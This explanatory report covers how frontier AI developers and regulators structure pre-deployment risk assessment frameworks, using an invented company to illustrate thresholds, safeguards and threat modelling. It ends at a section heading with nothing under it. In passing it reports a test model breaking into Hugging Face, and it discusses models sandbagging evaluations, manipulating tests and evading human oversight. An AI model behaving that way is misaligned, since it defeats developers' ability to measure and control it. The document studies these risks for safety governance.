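# Frontier AI risk assessment frameworks before deployment: their structure and their readiness for use

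## What a frontier AI risk assessment framework is

A frontier AI risk assessment framework is a standing written procedure that an AI developer uses to decide, before deploying a frontier model, whether the model's risks are acceptable. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Examples of these frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

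These frameworks address a narrow range of very severe harms. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they are most useful for large-scale harms that could plausibly happen, that existing tools such as search engines do not already make just as easy, and that could be sudden or irreversible. Each Forum member covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. To indicate scale, the Forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of economic damage.

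### A short history to 2025

The idea dates from 2023, when METR proposed that developers state in advance what level of ability their current protections can handle and what they will do when a model passes that level. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would need restrictions tight enough that no user could get that help, and security strong enough that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it lacked the restrictions, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff, and if it lacked the security, it should stop building models with such abilities. METR expected such voluntary promises to be too weak on their own and did not offer them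 as a substitute for regulation, but it hoped that more than one developer would end up with a "field-tested" policy that regulators could borrow from.

Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared, and OpenAI followed with a trial version later that year. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks, which would include when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

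### What goes in and what comes out

Larkspur, an invented company, has trained a model named L3 and wants to sell access to it. Its framework begins with threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. In one, a small gang with little technical training uses the model to break into the control systems of a city's water supply and shut off the water. Larkspur has also written down its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, which is a one in ten thousand chance per year that its model makes such an attack succeed.

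Nobody can measure that chance directly, so Larkspur uses two measurable proxies. Its risk indicator, a proxy for the danger the model poses, is the number of practice break-ins out of forty that L3 completes. Its control indicator, a proxy for how well the protections work, is the share of attack requests that its filters stop. If L3 completes twenty or more break-ins, the filters must stop 99 in 100 attack requests before any customer gets access. Twenty is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Safeguards are all the measures that reduce risk: filters, training the model to refuse, monitoring, limits on who has access, and protection of the weights.

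*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the same if-then arrangement and adds that the developer should model how the harm would come about to show why meeting the second number keeps the risk within tolerance. The developer should also leave a margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

The inputs to the framework are a model, threat models, test results and descriptions of safeguards. The outputs are a judgement of the residual risk (the risk left once safeguards are counted), a set of conditions, and a decision. In Larkspur's case, testers run the forty break-ins and L3 completes twelve. The testers judge the risk acceptable, and the chief executive approves the release on condition that the company tests L3 again in three months. Each use of the framework on a model or group of models is called an assessment.

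Real procedures involve more people. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report, a document containing the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement of risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and then the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The report must include an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. It appears every three to six months and covers several models together, so it is not timed to each release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

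A safety case is more demanding than a risk report. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Whoever writes one bears the burden of proof for a single conclusion, and a critic can attack the argument step by step. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described safety cases as something it was still building towards, and doubted that it could soon make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

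### The model, the assessment and the framework

The safety of Larkspur's release depends on three things, each of which can be sound or unsound regardless of the others.

Whether L3 can help a gang shut off a city's water is a fact about the model and doesn't depend on what the testers write down.

The assessment of L3 may be poor even if the framework is good. Suppose the testers gave L3 only one attempt at each break-in. With ten attempts, which any gang could make, it completes twenty-six, so the rule about filters should have applied. The fault is in elicitation, the testers' effort to get the most out of a model. Anthropic reported a similar fault after the first year of its policy. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

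The framework may be poor even if the assessors do everything right. Suppose L3 gets its ten attempts at each task and completes fifteen of the forty. That is below the threshold of twenty, so Larkspur releases it with ordinary filters. But the person who wrote the framework chose twenty because it is half of forty, and nobody checked whether a gang could already do the damage with a model that completes fifteen. Because the error is in the rule, a careful assessment leads to a bad decision, and will do so again for L4 and L5 even if the testing improves.

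If L3 is harmless, its release can go smoothly even when the testers are careless and the threshold is arbitrary. That outcome isn't evidence that Larkspur's framework works, because deciding by coin toss could have led to the same result. Larkspur's managers will still be tempted to count it as a success. A single bad outcome isn't conclusive evidence against the framework either, because any risk tolerance above zero allows for some bad outcomes.

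In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The company also found that another model, Astra, might have reached the highest threshold for cyberattack ability. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI believed its framework, mostly written in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said more mildly that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Both accounts imply that a better assessment of Astra would not have been enough, because the framework itself needed to change.

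### What "before deployment" now covers

Deployment means putting a model to use. It is external when customers use the model and internal when the developer's own staff or systems do. A single check just before public launch, which the phrase "before deployment" suggests, would miss any earlier internal use. If Larkspur's engineers had L3 writing code on company servers for six weeks before the testers began, a framework that applies only to customer releases would not have covered those weeks.

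This worry dates back to the first frameworks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warned that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if it leaked, was stolen, or caused damage during internal use. Testing practice has lagged behind. In September 2026, researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, observed that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes placing evaluators inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety, urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

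Current coverage of internal use is partial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model if it could pose risks of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) or of automated research well beyond those of earlier models. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that it is using such a model internally, so the public may learn of the risk well after that use begins.

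Some developers have moved safety checks earlier, into training. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for models at its highest threshold, regardless of release plans. In August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. A month later it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its November guide, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, took a similar view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are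 still building the model. A framework therefore needs several decision points. Larkspur would have to decide about L3 before giving it to its engineers and again before giving it to its customers.

### Validity, reliability and production use

Validity and reliability, two terms from measurement theory, help in judging these assessments. A test or procedure is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Larkspur's forty break-ins are a valid test of the water-supply threat only if models that do well on them would also do well against a real utility. A test or procedure is reliable if different assessors, or the same ones on another day, reach the same result from the same evidence. Two teams that each allow L3 one attempt per break-in will both count about twelve, so their result is reliable even though it is wrong.

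Validity and reliability can conflict. In 2023 the UK government wanted thresholds so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. It also thought it unlikely that any set of specific tests would catch all the risks, and suggested that assessors also consider expert forecasts and odd findings from open-ended exploration. That should improve validity, but it leaves more room for assessors to disagree. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. In February 2026 it said that showing a model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its current policy no longer specifies in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and calls for strong arguments instead. Anthropic concedes in the policy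 that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

A framework is in production use when its result decides whether the developer deploys a real model. Larkspur could first try its framework on an old model it already understands, where no decision depends on the result. Production use begins when the chief executive is prepared to hold L3 back because of the result. Deciding how much evidence should come before that step is difficult, partly because the usual source of such evidence is in doubt.

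### Why accidents may not teach enough

Safety procedures in aviation and other high-risk industries improved largely through investigating what caused accidents. Engineers also recorded how often components failed, which let them calculate risks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers that exist often come from expert opinion, because there is little data on past failures.

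Stelling and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the old method will work for frontier AI. Some harms, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, could be irreversible or global, in which case the procedure must prevent even the first accident. Abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, so a lesson from one model may be out of date by the next. (Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026.) Competition may also push developers to move on before they have learned a lesson.

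Their other reason is that an advanced model might conceal its abilities during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. If L3 completed only twelve break-ins because it recognised the practice network and held back, Larkspur's evidence is very weak, and an uneventful test period adds almost nothing to it. Developers take the possibility seriously. In its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that its case against sabotage by its models will always hold, since the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers models' awareness of evaluations in the same section as external validity, meaning whether test results carry over to real use.

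Developers can still learn from small failures without waiting for a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. It has also begun to publish an incident record. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports covering the previous six months.

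It worked because few people had access, someone was watching, and the company could still undo the damage. In the Hugging Face break-in, no one was watching. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model involved because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer can learn from small failures only in the models it has chosen to watch closely, and it bases that choice on an earlier risk assessment, which may be wrong.

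## The components of a framework and what the law requires

Larkspur's framework so far consists of a threat model, a risk tolerance, a threshold and a rule about filters. Real frameworks have more parts. METR compared the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 and found nine recurring elements. Only six frameworks had all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

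### The nine elements and the classic sequence

People who manage risk in engineering or finance usually work through five steps. They plan, which includes settling who is responsible and how much risk is tolerable; identify what could go wrong; analyse how likely and how harmful it would be; evaluate the result against the tolerance; and mitigate whatever exceeds it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) adapts this tradition to AI in four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (another name for mitigation) and risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and who is accountable for them. The table shows roughly where METR's nine elements fit in each scheme.

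| Element | What it does | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Classic step | Part in Campos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Trigger stronger safeguards | 9 | Evaluation | Analysis and evaluation |
| Full elicitation | Guards against underestimating a model | 7 | Analysis | Analysis and evaluation |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Fixes when tests take place | 9 | Planning | Analysis and evaluation |
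| Conditions for halting deployment | Stop a release if safeguards aren't ready | 9 | Evaluation | Analysis and evaluation |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop further training if safeguards aren't ready | 8 | Evaluation | Analysis and evaluation |
| Model weight security | Keeps thieves from taking the model | 11 | Mitigation | Treatment |
| Deployment mitigations | Make misuse harder | 12 | Mitigation | Treatment |
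| Accountability | Provides oversight from inside or outside the company | 12 | Planning | Governance |
| Updating the policy | Provides for revision as knowledge improves | 12 | Planning | Governance |

METR counted whether an element was present, so a weak version counted as much as a strong one. All twelve frameworks had something on accountability, but the governance section in the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming a committee or a position. The frameworks also cover different risks. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but mostly not the sudden, large-scale kind that the other companies address.

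Elicitation is the least common element of these frameworks. xAI relies more on numerical benchmarks than most companies do, but METR lists xAI's framework among those with no commitment to full elicitation and no schedule for testing. A low score under such a framework could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the test failed to elicit it.

The nine elements do not include risk identification, which comes early in both of the older schemes. METR treats threat models as background to the thresholds, and most companies start from a short list of dangers they chose beforehand. Google commits to keep looking for others. OpenAI adds a danger to its main list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that fail any of these criteria can go on a secondary research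 list, which includes sandbagging and nuclear weapons.

The frameworks include the other steps but leave them incomplete. Companies usually state who decides and when, but seldom how much risk they would tolerate. Their tests measure what a model can do, which is only one factor in the likelihood of harm. They often evaluate the results against a standard worded in general terms. Google wants mitigations to reduce risk to "an acceptable level", and OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it.

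Campos and colleagues propose that developers first state a risk tolerance, as a probability and a severity, and then derive the thresholds from it. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Google explains its vagueness by saying that the science is still developing and that assessments will often be partly subjective. This justifies uncertainty about whether a model is within the tolerance, but it doesn't justify leaving the tolerance unstated, because a developer can choose one without better measurements.

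### How the parts depend on one another

A framework can contain most of these elements and still not determine what a developer must do. Suppose Larkspur has a threshold of twenty break-ins but no rule about filters, and L3 completes twenty-six. Everyone would agree that L3 is over the threshold, but the framework wouldn't specify what happens next. The managers would then have to devise a safeguard in the week before launch, when a delay would hurt them most.

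Suppose the framework requires filters but contains no test for them. If Larkspur installs filters that stop 60% of attack requests, it has still complied with its own rule.

OpenAI's framework provides for both missing pieces. Staff list the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and then decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework has little force as a commitment. The company has promised to set a standard for each safeguard, but outsiders can't tell from the framework how high those standards will be.

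When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it had not yet worked out adequate safeguards for Critical, its most dangerous category. By default, it must halt further development until it has specified them. This default became relevant on 7 August 2026, with the warning about Astra in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer whose framework had no corresponding provision would have had no agreed starting point that day.

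Other elements depend on each other in less obvious ways. METR points out that filters and refusal training protect the public only while the developer controls the weights, because a thief can run the model without these safeguards. A rule about halting deployment needs a test before deployment. Because a model may improve unobserved between tests, Google sets "alert thresholds" designed to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

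### Three current frameworks compared

The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI frameworks all have the main elements but connect them differently. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
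| Levels | One threshold for each danger, with chemical and biological weapons split into known and novel | "Tracked" levels for significant harm, "critical" levels for severe harm | "High" and "Critical" |
| What follows when a model reaches a level | Planned company measures, with stronger measures recommended for the whole industry | Safeguards and a residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development, or a halt if none exist |
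| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |

Google's procedure is the closest to the classic sequence. The company identifies risks, assesses the "inherent" risk before any safeguards, applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk and decides whether to accept it. A model that reaches no tracked or critical level counts as acceptable without further argument. The early tests are therefore very important, because if they wrongly place a model below these levels, nobody carries out the later steps.

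The companies differ most over how to handle a dangerous model that stays in-house. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when outsiders will use the model. For dangers related to automated research and misalignment, it also requires deployment safeguards for "high-risk" internal uses, but development can continue without them. OpenAI would, by default, stop developing a model at its Critical level. Anthropic's thresholds don't automatically stop anything, for reasons the company explained when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

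Google and Anthropic also treat comparisons with rivals differently. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections, Google may treat this as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic can make a similar argument, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. These requirements seem sensible, because every developer can make the same argument at once, and the industry's total risk can then grow without any company believing that it has added much.

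### Anthropic's move away from fixed safeguards

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was the best-known example of a framework that tied each threshold to a fixed set of required protections, known as an AI Safety Level. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

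Version 3 instead has a three-column table. The first column lists the thresholds, the second what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the third what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second and third columns are similar for models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, including filters and checks on trusted users, and expects to meet the industry standard.

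For automated AI research, Anthropic's own plans differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. It plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, examine its models' alignment, and make its internal attack team better at defeating safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find flaws. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models won't make anyone, including state-backed teams and malicious insiders, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the controls apply even to a company's chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard on its own.

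Anthropic gave several reasons for the change, including that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and developers release more powerful models before such studies finish.

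Another reason was that the strongest security for model weights may not yet be achievable. RAND, an American research institute, judged the top level of its security scale, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

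Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold. Admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

The current policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will hold back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will hold back until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but it has not committed to one in this situation, which was the one that worried it when it rewrote the policy.

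Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke such a commitment would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. A company that admits to high risk in a report and defends the release anyway won't face the same reaction. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new risk reports. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

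Even so, their view became more favourable. The old commitment was weaker than many people believed, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also give the new policy credit because Anthropic kept all its existing protections and will now explain its reasons for going ahead.

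Anthropic's strongest point is about ambiguity, because a fixed pairing of thresholds and safeguards works only if tests can show which side of the threshold a model is on. But replacing required safeguards with a "strong argument" creates another difficulty, because someone must decide whether the argument is strong. At Anthropic, that is usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. A developer could instead keep the fixed pairing and apply the safeguards whenever it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with its biological safeguards in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable, but it objects that the next set of safeguards may be far more burdensome.

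The new arrangement soon faced a serious test when Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company can meet this threshold by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic said that it was relying on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

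The judgement had been close for months. METR reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August risk report without redactions and calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Under version 2, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, even if it had reached only the lower of the two research thresholds. Now, after the finding, Anthropic must do the security and monitoring work described above and produce reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The public has little basis for judging the finding. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration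 it expects or when, and that METR could not publish some of the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

### What the law requires

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers frameworks.

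That chapter follows the classic sequence more closely than most company frameworks do. Signatories must always consider four risks, and look for others: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable and what safeguards each tier requires. It must also cover when the developer will run lighter tests during development, when it expects to pass its current highest tier, how outside bodies influence decisions, who is responsible for what, and how the framework will change.

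The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a company that refuses to sign the Code can still be fined. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches the following:

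- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- defining thresholds for dangerous abilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying mitigations according to the results
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
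- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing all of this internally
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around human oversight

The law sets no minimum standard for most of these components, but it requires developers to describe their approach and follow it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish a framework, makes false statements about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal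 use.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the reasoning behind this approach. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be wrong, but waiting for certainty could leave people unprotected. California therefore trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own procedures, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. According to the report, the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and needs better arrangements for independent evaluation.

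Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks can reward vagueness. If Larkspur promises that its filters will stop 99 in 100 attack requests and they stop 95, it has broken its framework, but the Attorney General would find a breach much harder to prove if the company had promised only "appropriate" filters. The Code reduces this problem in Europe by requiring measurable tiers. The possible fines are also larger there. With a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, Larkspur could face a European fine of up to €30 million.

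Companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have responded by writing separate documents to address their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. The newer document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a main category in the older one.

California law and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* define the risks they cover differently. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone judging a company's framework therefore needs to find out which document the company uses to make decisions and which one a regulator could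 enforce.

Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025, then amended to resemble SB 53, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count Illinois as the other state with a framework modelled on California's.

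### A template to fill in

A developer that has to meet these requirements can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary company, with sample wording, gaps to fill and notes in brackets. METR based it mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter and placed it in the public domain. The table adapts the template's main fields to one risk, the attack on the water supply, with entries Larkspur might write.

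| Field | Larkspur's entry |
|---|---|
| Risk scenario | A gang with little technical training uses the model to shut off a city's water |
| Risk tolerance | A one in ten thousand chance per year that the model makes such an attack succeed |
| Tier and measure | The model completes at least twenty of forty practice break-ins, with ten attempts at each |
| Before developing a model at this tier | Security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights |
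| Before staff use it | Minimal permissions, automatic monitoring, human approval for high-stakes actions |
| Before customers use it | Identity checks for advanced cyber work, monitoring, and filters that stop 99 in 100 attack requests in tests |
| Safety margin | Apply the same rules from sixteen break-ins, in case testers have missed some of the model's ability |
| When to test | At each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), after each later stage of training, and before new teams or tools gain access |
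| Forecast | A 50% chance of reaching the next tier within eight months, with the reasoning and main uncertainties |
| Decision | The chief executive decides, after reading the test results and an outside evaluator's comments |
| If the risk is unacceptable | Stop, add safeguards and assess again; restrict or withdraw a model already on sale |
| When to revise | Every year, and sooner after a serious incident or a material change |

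The three "before" rows are the most useful feature of the design because they tie each safeguard to a particular moment, so Larkspur can't discover after six weeks of internal use that a rule should have applied on the first day. The specimen also has a shorter route for a model that closely resembles one the developer has already found safe. To qualify, the new model must bring no new risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and have no other known change that could materially increase the risk. Larkspur could use this route for a minor update to L3, but it would have to do a full assessment for any risk where the update didn't meet these conditions.

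Larkspur would need a table like this for every risk, and would then need to judge all the risks together. Three risks might each be just within tolerance and still add up to more than the company would accept. METR notes that the Code requires some process for judging the total but doesn't prescribe a particular one.

METR also warns that its sample safeguards may be inadequate and that it doesn't necessarily consider the sample framework ideal. Some of the framework is also dated, such as its tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it solves, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. That was a reasonable tier to aim at in August 2025. A year later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra could attack well-defended systems without human help, so a frontier developer that copied METR's tier today would probably find that its model had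 already passed it. Under the Code, the developer would then have to define a higher tier.

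## Identifying risks and setting thresholds

Larkspur set its threshold at twenty break-ins because twenty is half of forty. To give the number a better basis, the company has to derive it from a harm in five steps: list the known risks, search for unknown ones, write threat models, state a risk tolerance, and work out from that tolerance how good its safeguards must be at each level of model ability. Campos and colleagues note that a developer can do nearly all of this before the final model exists. Only testing the model itself and looking for unexpected behaviour have to wait.

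### Listing known risks and looking for others

Lists of known risks are easy to find. MIT's AI Risk Repository catalogues a large number, many of which overlap. Campos and colleagues propose that developers start from such sources and leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, with the reason recorded in writing. Under this rule, Larkspur would need a documented reason to ignore large-scale voter manipulation. Most companies instead start from their own short lists and never have to explain what they left out.

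The usual way to look for unknown risks is open-ended red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company probe a model for dangers without a fixed set of categories. Campos and colleagues give long context as an example of what this might find. An assessor might judge a model safe because it learned little about pathogens in training, but if the model can take in very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge. Such a discovery changes the threat model, so the assessors have to redo the analysis that depended on it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that some developers also study how people use models after release and consult experts in fields outside their current list.

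Red teaming depends on the testers' imagination. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic alternative, in which assessors list a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can act on and the parts of society it could affect, and ask what could go wrong with each. But this produces a number of scenarios that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls "potentially overwhelming".

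### Writing threat models

Analysts can start a threat model with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help cause it. They can also start with one of the AI model's capabilities and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both.

There are too many possible threat models to write them all. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management, sort cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and favour kinds of attack that have happened before. A companion study of cyberattacks ended up with nine scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues concede that this selection could miss something new, such as an AI agent that attacks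 self-driving cars with a self-spreading program, but they think such cases make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

The next job is to break each scenario into steps and put numbers on them, which turns the threat model into a risk model. The basic formula is

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

When an attack needs every step to work, the analyst estimates each step's chance of success, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiplies these to get the attack's overall chance of success. When either of two routes would work, such as a deceptive email or an unpatched flaw, the analyst multiplies their chances of failure and subtracts the result from one.

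Larkspur's water-supply scenario has three steps, and all its numbers are invented. Without AI, a gang has a 20% chance of getting into the utility's office network, a 5% chance of crossing from there into the control systems, and a 10% chance of shutting off the water and keeping it off. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.1%. If L3 helps only with the second step and doubles the chance there to 10%, the overall chance rises to 0.2%, so the model adds 0.1 percentage points.

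If L3 doubled the chance at all three steps, the overall chance would be eight times as high, at 0.8%. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities probably rise together, since a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too. A framework that tests one ability at a time can therefore find several modest improvements but miss their large combined effect.

### Stating a tolerance and deriving the indicators

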